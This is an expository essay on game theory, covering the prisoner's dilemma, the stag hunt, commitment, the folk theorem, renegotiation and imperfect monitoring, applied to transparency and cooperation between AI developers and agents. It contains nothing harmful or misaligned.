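# Verifiable transparency and cooperation: commitment, disclosure and the folk theorem in games between AI developers and AI agents

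## What problem is transparency meant to solve?

Verifiable transparency lets one party learn something about another and check it without relying on the other's word. Arms inspections and audited company accounts are examples. Researchers who study competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI), or dealings between AI systems that act on their own, are interested in it because it might let rivals cooperate where each would otherwise have good reason to cheat. Whether it can depends a good deal on what becomes visible and when.

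The tools for working this out come from game theory, the mathematical study of games. A game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values the outcome. The players may be people, firms, states or computer programs.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Rand Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher began experimenting with the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of these games, in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole.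 If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. The four payoffs are T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, the payoffs could be T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

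| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

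Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and rise from 3 to 5. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why the concept matters. If a prediction is not an equilibrium, the players cannot all believe it, because at least one of them, believing it, would do something else.

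Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is the better choice. Defecting gives Row 5 rather than 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if Column defects. Learning more about Column's character, budget or plans doesn't change those numbers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) concludes that no improvement in understanding or communication would help the players of this game. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that transparency will produce cooperation.

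### The stag hunt

Other games look similar but have a different obstacle. In the stag hunt, a fable from Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner, because sharing a stag is worth 4 and hunting hare is worth only 3. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hare apart, because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The obstacle to the better equilibrium is doubt about the partner. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so a hunter must be more than 75 per cent sure of the partner for stag to be the better choice.

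Such doubt can last a very long time. Myerson imagines two islands where people play this type of game every day, with the same payoffs on both. Everyone on one island expects friendliness and gets 50, while everyone on the other expects aggression and gets 20. A person who acts friendly on the second island gets 0 instead of 20, so no one there can improve the outcome alone.

In the stag hunt, information removes the doubt that prevents cooperation. If the hunters move in turn and the second can see what the first has done, the first hunts stag and the second follows. Critics of the prisoner's dilemma, including Ken Binmore, have argued that the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation because cooperation is an equilibrium in it. When cooperation is not an equilibrium, they say, the "problem" of reaching it has no solution. The objection is fair up to a point, since every way out of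 the prisoner's dilemma that game theorists offer changes the game, for example by adding later rounds or a means of making promises binding. It therefore matters which of the two payoff tables fits a given rivalry, including the race between AI developers.

### What a player can reveal

"Transparency" covers at least three kinds of information that one player may learn about another. The first is the other player's past actions, such as whether it delivered the goods, kept to a quota or dismantled the missiles. The second is its strategy, the rule it will follow from now on, including how it would respond to events that may never happen. The third is private facts, such as its costs, capabilities or how much it stands to gain by cheating.

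Revealing private facts and making commitments credible solve different problems. Suppose that two players would actually get only 2, not 5, from defecting against a cooperator. With T at 2 and the other payoffs unchanged, neither has a reason to defect against a cooperator, and the game is a stag hunt. But if each believes that the other's T is 5, each expects the other to defect, and so defects too. Good evidence about payoffs would help these players cooperate. If T really were 5 for both, the same evidence would only confirm their fears. Dafoe and colleagues make the same distinction between information problems and commitment problems, where a commitment problem is the inability to make a credible promise or threat. They cite a school of thought in political science which holds that rational players fail to cooperate only when at least one of these problems is present, and they add that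 in practice the two tend to be entangled.

### Disclosure, verification and commitment

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between disclosure, verification and commitment. Disclosure is making a claim, such as a company's announcement that it has stopped making a product. Verification is a check that makes the claim credible to someone who does not trust the claimant, such as an inspection of the company's factory by a rival. Commitment means that the claimant cannot later act otherwise. The company would commit itself by demolishing the factory, at least until it could build another.

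The economist Thomas Schelling did most to show why the last of these deserves separate treatment. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he observes that true things are easier to prove than false ones. A person can prove their income, for example, by opening books that a reputable firm has audited. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer can make that the real limit by entering an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. Once the seller has seen the bet, they can take $16,000 or nothing. Schelling's general point was that a player can gain power over an opponent by giving up its own freedom of choice. According to Myerson, John Harsanyi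 and Reinhard Selten, who rebuilt game theory in the 1960s and 1970s, credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

Any of the three can be missing while the others are in place. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side cannot see a needless surrender of flexibility. A strategy can also be visible without being binding. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined "transparent" players whose intentions anyone can read, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty of explaining why a player would carry out an intention once it pays to ignore it. Software has the same weakness. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, lists obstacles to cooperation through published code, including that readers may be unable to inspect all of it and that its owner may alter it after the inspection.

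Commitments can also be more or less binding. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the buyer's commitment is only as binding as that deal is hard to arrange.

### Why seeing is not enough, and why a plain promise backfires

With these distinctions in hand, the effect of each sort of transparency on the prisoner's dilemma is a matter of reading the table.

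A perfect record of past actions is useless in a game that two players play only once, choosing at the same moment. By the time each learns what the other did, both have their payoffs, and there is no later move in which either can respond to a defection.

Letting one player watch the other move first does not help either. Column gets 5 rather than 3 by defecting if Row has cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if Row has defected, so Column defects in both cases. Row can predict this and defects too. David Hume described the situation two centuries before Flood and Dresher, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. He therefore offers none, and both lose their harvests.

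A binding, fully verified promise to cooperate unconditionally makes Row worse off in the prisoner's dilemma. Column now knows that Row will play the top row of the table, and so defects to get 5 instead of 3, leaving Row with 0. In a stag hunt the same promise would be enough, because a hunter who knows that the partner will be there prefers 4 to 3. An unconditional promise removes doubt about what the other player will do, but that doubt isn't what prevents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

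A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes one player's action depend on what the other does. Suppose Row binds itself to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect otherwise. Column can then no longer get the payoff of 5. It gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates out of self-interest.

| Row has visibly bound itself to | Column gets by cooperating | Column gets by defecting | Row ends with |
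|---|---|---|---|
| defect, whatever Column does | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cooperate, whatever Column does | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| cooperate only if Column does | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) uses two small games to draw the same contrast. He finds that in a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, both players must promise to cooperate. If they move in turn, the second player must be able to make a promise that depends on what the first player does. In the other game, one unconditional promise is enough, because it makes cooperation safe for a player who had no wish to cheat. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports a similar result for a different game, in which players can read one another's strategies before one of them divides a resource. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones against cooperative opponents, but strictly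 less against defectors.

The third line of the table assumes two conditions. The first is that the promise is strong enough to bind Row. If Row moves second and has promised to return cooperation, it still prefers 5 to 3 when it acts, so it will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the 2 points it would gain. Schelling adds that enforcement requires the ability to detect a breach as well as the power to punish it. He thought the disarmament talks of his day showed how hard both were to obtain, even for governments that badly wanted an agreement.

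The other condition concerns timing. When both players act at once, neither can see the other's move first, so a rule like "cooperate only if the other does" has to respond to the other's rule instead. The two rules together may not determine what happens. If each player's rule is to copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

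### Repetition

Hume's farmers would behave differently if they expected to be neighbours for thirty harvests. Schelling thought agreements ordinarily hold without courts because each side would lose future bargains worth more than the gain from cheating now. He suggested that parties to a single exchange could create the same incentive by dividing it into stages. For example, if two donors have each promised the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other pays, they can give the money in many small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith.

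A repeated game is the same game played over many rounds, in which a player can base its move on what it saw earlier. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. δ can represent either impatience or the risk that the game ends. A perfectly patient player who sees a one in ten chance after each round that the game will end also has a δ of 0.9. John Nash noted this equivalence in a brief comment on Flood and Dresher's first experiment, in which two colleagues played the dilemma a hundred times in a row.

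When the game is repeated, the record of past actions becomes useful, as it was not in a single encounter, because players can now respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, though mutual defection remains one. In this respect the repeated dilemma resembles a stag hunt, as the forum essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues. However, the repeated dilemma has several cooperative equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones.

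There are two routes from defection to cooperation, and they require different kinds of transparency. In the first, players meet repeatedly, observe what the others have done and punish cheating over time. The results known as the folk theorem state what sufficiently patient players can sustain this way. The second can work even in a single encounter, provided that each player can read the other's conditional strategy in advance and neither can change its own afterwards. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes players who do this by submitting programs that inspect each other, which lets a player choose the strategy "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". An equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium, and the "program" may be software, the weights of an AI model,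 a company's bylaws or a constitution.

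## What does the folk theorem prove about cooperation that can be observed?

When players repeat the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, each can punish a defection in later rounds, and simple arithmetic shows how patient they must be for this to deter cheating. Suppose both players see every move as soon as the round ends, and both use a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round.

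A player who never cheats gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets T once and then P for ever, because the other has stopped cooperating and the best reply to constant defection is to defect. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

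With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At that value, cooperating and defecting are both worth exactly 6. Perfectly patient players would need only a 50% chance of another round after each one. The threshold rises with the temptation payoff, T. If T were 21 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

### The theorem

Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is one case of a much more general result, whose exact statement needs two definitions.

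Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play would produce them, whether or not anyone has a reason to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feasible payoffs are those in the four cells of the table and all weighted averages of them. For instance, players who take turns exploiting each other get about 2.5 each per round if they are patient.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player who faces constant defection can defect too. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax payoff, because the player could do better by playing its best response in each round.

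Under perfect monitoring, any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided δ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove this in a few lines in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Everyone follows the pattern of play that produces the target payoffs, and if one player deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff forever. The deviating player gains once but loses in every later round, so a player who is patient enough does worse by deviating.

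### Threats that players would carry out

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It now has many versions, which Rasmusen (1992) attributes to different definitions of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" in the loose claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes.

The definition of equilibrium matters most here, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Aumann (2005) illustrates this in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, with a game between Rowena and Colin. Each year Rowena divides either evenly, so that both get 10, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and Colin gets 1. Colin can accept the division or cancel it, in which case both get nothing. If Colin threatens to cancel every division after the first greedy one, and δ is at least 0.9, Rowena does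 best to divide evenly for ever. But if she is greedy anyway, Colin would lose 1 a year by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so she has little reason to believe him.

Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection excludes such threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur when the players follow those strategies.

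Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat that passes this test. After any deviation, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, where by definition no player gains by deviating alone. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. The threat only supports payoffs higher than those of the one-shot equilibrium. This restriction doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where the one-shot equilibrium already holds both players to their minimax payoff of 1. But the threat is no use to Colin, because Rowena gets 100 in the one-shot equilibrium of his game.

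In *Long-term competition*, first circulated in 1976, Aumann and Shapley (1994) recovered the full range of payoffs. Ariel Rubinstein did so independently at the same time. In Aumann and Shapley's equilibria, players punish a deviator only until it has lost what it gained, and they also punish anyone who fails to do their part in the punishment. If Colin lets a greedy division pass, Rowena must punish him by being greedy again. Aumann compares this with a driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe and a policeman who refuses bribes, because each fears being reported.

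That proof assumes players who don't discount the future at all. With any discounting, the chain of punishments can break down. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 per round while holding an offender to 0. The threat against a reluctant punisher must then be harsher than the original punishment, the threat behind that one harsher still, and so on. Players who don't discount could make each punishment longer than the last, but when δ is below 1, the distant rounds of a long punishment add almost nothing to its severity.

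### How the general proof works

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain with a single punishment. After any deviation, the players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the target path. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but short enough that completing it is better for each player than getting the minimax payoff forever.

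In the prisoner's dilemma, the shorter the punishment, the more patient players must be for it to deter cheating. A player who defects gains 2 immediately and then loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so a punishment of n rounds deters cheating if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is at least 1. One round is never enough because δ is less than 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is above about 0.62, and three if it is above about 0.54. As n grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, which is the threshold for grim trigger.

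With three or more players, there may be no way for all of them to minimax one another at once. The proof instead punishes one player at a time and pays the others for their trouble:

1. Everyone follows the target path.
2. If a player deviates, the others minimax it for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The players then settle on a new path. It gives the offender a little less than the original target, and gives every other player a small bonus over what it would get there had it been the offender.

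If a player deviates in the second or third phase, play returns to the second phase and the others punish that player. The player being punished can't gain by deviating, since it already gets the most that the others allow and deviating only prolongs the punishment. Punishers may lose a lot for a fixed number of rounds, but the bonus they receive afterwards lasts forever and outweighs the loss if δ is close enough to 1.

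The bonus is possible only if the players' interests can be separated. Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium pays less than 1/4 on average, however patient the players are. Whatever the equilibrium prescribes, even random choices, at least one player could secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in the current round. If w is the worst average payoff in any such equilibrium, that player would also get at least w on average afterwards, so w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4. Since all three always get the same payoff, nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender.

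Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases with a "full dimensionality" condition, which requires the set of feasible payoffs above the minimax level to have as many dimensions as there are players. Few games fail this condition, and the theorem holds without it when there are only two players.

### What the players have to see

In these proofs, every punishment begins after the other players notice a deviation. Sorin's handbook survey, *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992), explicitly assumes that all players learn everyone's moves after each stage. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) also restates the theorem under perfect monitoring before relaxing that condition. The theorem therefore assumes that players can observe deviations, and late or noisy observation needs a different analysis.

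The players see past actions but not one another's strategies. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', but the theorem does not explain how the players came to expect those strategies.

The target path must also be definite enough that players can see a departure from it, which Sorin calls crucial. If two players agree to alternate, they can tell at once when one of them takes an extra turn. If they instead agree that each will choose every move by a private coin toss, no single move can prove that someone cheated. The same problem arises in games where the harshest punishment requires the punisher to act unpredictably, because the others see the move but not the coin toss behind it. Fudenberg and Maskin solve it by adjusting later rewards so that the punisher is indifferent between its possible moves and has no reason to cheat on the toss.

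These adjustments depend on knowing δ precisely, which is hard when the player is a rival. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies strategies that are optimal for every sufficiently high value of δ. A folk theorem still holds under perfect monitoring, with the minimax payoff modified because fewer punishments are available. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players can punish without randomizing, they need only know that everyone's δ is above the threshold. Cooperation therefore depends on how patient each player is, which is private information, but a rough idea of it is enough if everyone can see the moves.

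### A known last round

Perfect observation doesn't help players cooperate if they know when the game will end. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times. Round 100 has no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99 and know that nothing they do then will change round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, carries back to the first round. Sorin shows that every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated dilemma leads to defection in every round, even if threats don't have to be credible.

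The argument depends on both players being certain of the end date and of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often seem to cooperate in long finite games, and they build on an explanation from David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If there is even a small chance that the other player is a "crazy" type who will cooperate until someone defects, an ordinary player may cooperate for most of the game to keep the other player cooperating. Some doubt about the other player's type therefore supports cooperation that would unravel under full knowledge. But by choosing the kind of craziness, Fudenberg and Maskin can support nearly any outcome that the infinite game allows, even when the chance of craziness is tiny.

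Backward induction also need not rule out cooperation when the one-shot game has several equilibria. Suppose two players finish a series of prisoner's dilemmas with three rounds of the stag hunt, in which hunting stag together gives each player 4 and hunting hare gives 3. They can agree to hunt stag at the end if nobody has defected, and hare otherwise. A player who defects in the last dilemma then gains 2 but loses 3 in the stag hunts (ignoring discounting). The threat is credible because hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna used good and bad equilibria in the closing rounds in this way to prove folk theorems for finitely repeated games.

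A random ending avoids the problem because the players never know which round is the last. A race that stops when someone wins is harder to classify, because a player's own move can end it.

### Too many equilibria

According to the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, neither an infinite horizon nor a random end date satisfactorily solves the failure of cooperation in finite games. One reason for this view is that the folk theorem shows cooperation can be an equilibrium but doesn't rule out the other equilibria. Constant defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma however patient the players are.

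There are many equilibria between these extremes. Sorin mentions one in which the players cooperate only in prime-numbered rounds. Other equilibria favour one player. Suppose Column always cooperates and Row defects in every second round, so that Row averages about 4 and Column about 1.5. If the only alternative is permanent mutual defection, which would give Column 1, a patient Column will accept this. Row's regular defections are part of the agreed pattern, so an inspector who recorded them accurately would find no violation.

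Better observation does not select among these outcomes. Two players who always defect can see every move, and each move confirms what they expected. The standard model can rule out hardly any behaviour, which Cavounidis and colleagues count among its undesirable consequences. This is a serious weakness in a theory of behaviour. Aumann and Shapley, who had long-term rivalry between nations in mind, conceded that the theory was still far from handling real applications. They thought the main difficulty was choosing a solution concept, the rule that determines which outcomes to predict.

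### Renegotiation

One way to narrow the range is to assume that the players can talk. But if they can agree on a good equilibrium at the start, they can also talk after one of them has cheated, and grim trigger then looks doubtful. It requires the victim to defect for ever, which leaves both players with 1 per round when they could agree to cooperate again and get 3. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find it inconsistent to expect players who believe cooperation is available to give it up because one of them once cheated. But if both players expect cheating to be forgiven, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters it.

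They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes play that both players would rather replace with what it prescribes after a different history. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the path before a defection to the path after it. A punishment passes if it makes the offender worse off without hurting the victim.

The prisoner's dilemma has such a punishment. After cheating, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both resume cooperation. With the running payoffs, the victim gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, so has no reason to waive the punishment. The offender gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 one round later, so cheating brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 2. The offender must also be willing to accept the punishment. Refusing brings 1 instead of 0 now, but the punishment is then repeated in the next round,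 where the offender gets 0 instead of 3. Accepting is therefore at least as good if δ ≥ 1/3.

| Response to a defection | Offender and victim get, per round of punishment | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Survives renegotiation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 1, 1 | 0.50 | No |
| Both defect for two rounds, then resume | 1, 1 | 0.62 | No |
| Offender cooperates for one round while victim defects, then resume | 0, 5 | 0.67 | Yes |

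Other punishments of this type work at lower values of δ. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at every δ for which it is subgame perfect. The possibility of renegotiation therefore changes how these players must punish but does not make cooperation harder to sustain.

Constant defection also passes the weak test, because it prescribes the same play after every history and so leaves the players no better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin define a stronger test, which an equilibrium passes only if no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would be better for both players at any point. For patient players of the prisoner's dilemma, only efficient outcomes pass, meaning that neither player can gain unless the other loses. This rules out constant defection but doesn't determine how the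 players divide the gains. The result assumes that the players always find a better agreement if a credible one exists. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests are right for three or more players, because a subset of the players could make its own deal.

Other games have less convenient punishments. Two firms that compete on quantity can still share the monopoly profit under the weak test, but only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third.

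In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1 and a loss or tie pays 0. Two players who took turns winning would average about 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 in the one-shot equilibrium, and the folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to 1/2. But an offender who responds well to a punishment always gets at least as much as the punisher, so punishing the offender also hurts the punisher. Players who are free to renegotiate get no more than 1/3 each, however patient they are, even though both see every move.

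## How quickly and how reliably must cheating be detected?

Most monitoring is slower and less accurate than the basic folk theorem assumes. An inspector may find a breach months late, miss it entirely or report one that never happened. The running example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and grim trigger as the punishment, shows how long the delay and how frequent each kind of error can be before cooperation breaks down.

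### Late detection

Suppose a player can cheat for k rounds before the other finds out. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round. The k rounds of 5 are worth 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and the later rounds are worth δᵏ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

With k = 1, this is the familiar threshold of δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the players can tolerate a lag of six rounds (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). At δ = 0.99, they can tolerate 68.

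For other payoffs, δᵏ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). If T were 21 instead of 5, this minimum would be 0.9, and cooperation between players with a δ of 0.9 would fail if cheating could go undetected for even a second round.

Dividing time into shorter rounds barely changes the tolerable lag in detecting cheating, because the limit depends on how much weight a payoff keeps after the delay. If each round becomes two half-rounds, δ rises to about 0.95 and the tolerable lag rises to 13 half-rounds, which is about the same length of time as before.

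### Missed cheating

Now suppose that a player who cheats in a given round is found out only with probability q, but that the punishment then starts at once. In *Lectures 5–6* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) treats the payoffs in the table as averages, so what a player actually gets in a round also depends on chance. A victim whose average payoff is 0 instead of 3 may therefore not be sure that it was cheated. A shop that loses customers, for instance, may not know whether a rival has secretly cut its prices or demand has fallen.

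A player who cheats once gains 2 immediately. With probability q it then loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which rearranges to q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.9, q must be at least 11%, and at δ = 0.99 just over 1% is enough. The threshold is the same for a player who plans to cheat until caught, because that player faces the same choice each round.

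At the 11% threshold, a persistent cheater gets away with nine rounds on average, but the same players could not sustain cooperation if detection always lagged by seven rounds. A random delay deters cheating better than a fixed delay of the same average length because the cheater may lose the gains from the early rounds, which count most.

### False alarms

Some monitors also report cheating when there has been none. Suppose both players see an alarm that goes off in 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate, and they respond to it with grim trigger. Let V be the total value of cooperating. A player gets 3 now. In the next round cooperation continues with probability 0.95, and otherwise mutual defection begins, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). So

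V = 3 + δ[0.95V + 0.05/(1 − δ)].

At δ = 0.9 this becomes V = 3.45 + 0.855V, which gives V ≈ 23.8. Without false alarms, V would be 30. Multiplying by 1 − δ converts these totals to per-round averages, so false alarms lower the value of cooperation from 3 to about 2.38, even though nobody cheats.

More patient players lose more from false alarms. The first one comes after 20 rounds on average and ends cooperation permanently. At δ = 0.99, the average payoff is only 1.34, because most of the future the players care about comes after that alarm. Wolitzky points out that as δ approaches 1, grim trigger with a noisy signal becomes worth no more than permanent defection.

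False alarms also weaken deterrence. Let d be the probability of an alarm when one player defects and f the probability when both cooperate. Cheating raises the risk of an alarm by only d − f, and the cooperation that an alarm would end is worth less than before. Cheating gains 2, while an alarm costs 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)) from the next round on. To deter cheating, δ(d − f) × 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)) must be at least 2, which rearranges to

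d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f.

At δ = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm must catch at least 21% of defections, compared with 11% when there are no false alarms.

### Punishments that end

Players can reduce their losses from false alarms by resuming cooperation after a fixed number of rounds. The table shows the effect at δ = 0.9 for an alarm that goes off after half of all defections and in 5% of cooperative rounds.

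| Mutual defection after an alarm | Average payoff if nobody cheats | Deters cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 2.78 | No |
| 4 rounds | 2.73 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 2.55 | Yes |
| For ever | 2.38 | Yes |

These figures come from the same equation for V, except that after n rounds of punishment the players cooperate again and their expected payoff returns to V. The average payoff is 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δf(1 − δⁿ)). The punishment deters cheating if 1 − δⁿ is at least (1 − δ)/(δ(d − 2f)), which is about 0.28 here, so three rounds are slightly too few.

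The players could do slightly better by tossing a coin that both can see after each alarm, to decide whether to ignore it or to defect for ever. Wolitzky calls this strategy "tolerant grim trigger" and shows that it is the best that players can do if both must take the same action after every history. With the running payoffs, the most it can give each player is

3 − 2f/(d − f),

which is 2.78 for the alarm in the table. Once δ is high enough for grim trigger to deter cheating, it has no further effect on this maximum. More patient players can ignore more alarms, but each punishment costs them more, and the two effects cancel. Only a better alarm raises the payoff. An alarm that missed half of all defections but never went off by mistake would let the players keep the full 3.

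### Price wars among firms that all comply

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to a cartel. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that a cartel can go through repeated price wars even if no member ever cheats. Economists had often taken a sudden collapse in prices as a sign that a cartel had broken down.

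In their model, several firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but it also falls when demand is weak, and the firms cannot observe demand directly. They agree to restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger price. When the price drops below it, for a fixed period they all produce as much as they would without a cartel, and then they restrict output again.

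A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm has a reason to overproduce. The firms can work this out, so when the price drops they know that weak demand is the cause. They fight the price war anyway, because while the others are producing competitively, a firm's best response is to do the same. If the firms excused low prices whenever they knew everyone had complied, overproducing would become profitable and compliance would end.

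Choosing a punishment involves the same trade-off as in the prisoner's dilemma. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, notes that a lower trigger price makes price wars rarer but cheating more tempting, while longer wars deter cheating better but waste more. The firms may do best to restrict output less than a monopolist would, because this leaves less to gain by cheating, so they need fewer and shorter price wars.

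In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week of cooperation, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. These values are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that ran American rail freight in the 1880s. Green and Porter describe this as presumptive evidence for their theory. They chose an industry that fitted their assumptions well, and they accept that those assumptions rule out many other industries.

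### What a shared signal can support

The market price is a public signal because all the firms see it. Trigger prices are only one way to use it. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed a method for finding all the equilibrium payoffs that such a signal can support by working with payoffs instead of strategies.

Their central idea is a self-generating set of payoffs. The players can obtain any payoffs in the set by taking some action now and receiving, after each possible signal, future payoffs that also belong to the set. These future payoffs must leave nobody with a reason to deviate now. All payoffs in such a set are equilibrium payoffs.

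Levin illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma under perfect monitoring. In the running example, the set would contain two outcomes, 3 each and 1 each. To get 3 each, the players cooperate now and continue with 3 each if both have cooperated, or with 1 each if not. This works if δ is at least 1/2. To get 1 each, they defect now and continue with 1 each whatever happens. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and we can show this without checking a strategy over infinitely many rounds.

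Abreu and colleagues also found that optimal equilibria can have a "bang-bang" property, meaning they need only extreme future payoffs. Tolerant grim trigger is an example, since each alarm leads either to full cooperation or to permanent defection.

All of these symmetric punishments are wasteful because they hurt everyone. Suppose an alarm indicates that someone may have cheated, but is equally likely to go off whether Row or Column cheats. The players could try to avoid the waste by compensating Column at Row's expense after each alarm. This would discourage Row from cheating, but Column would then gain from setting off the alarm.

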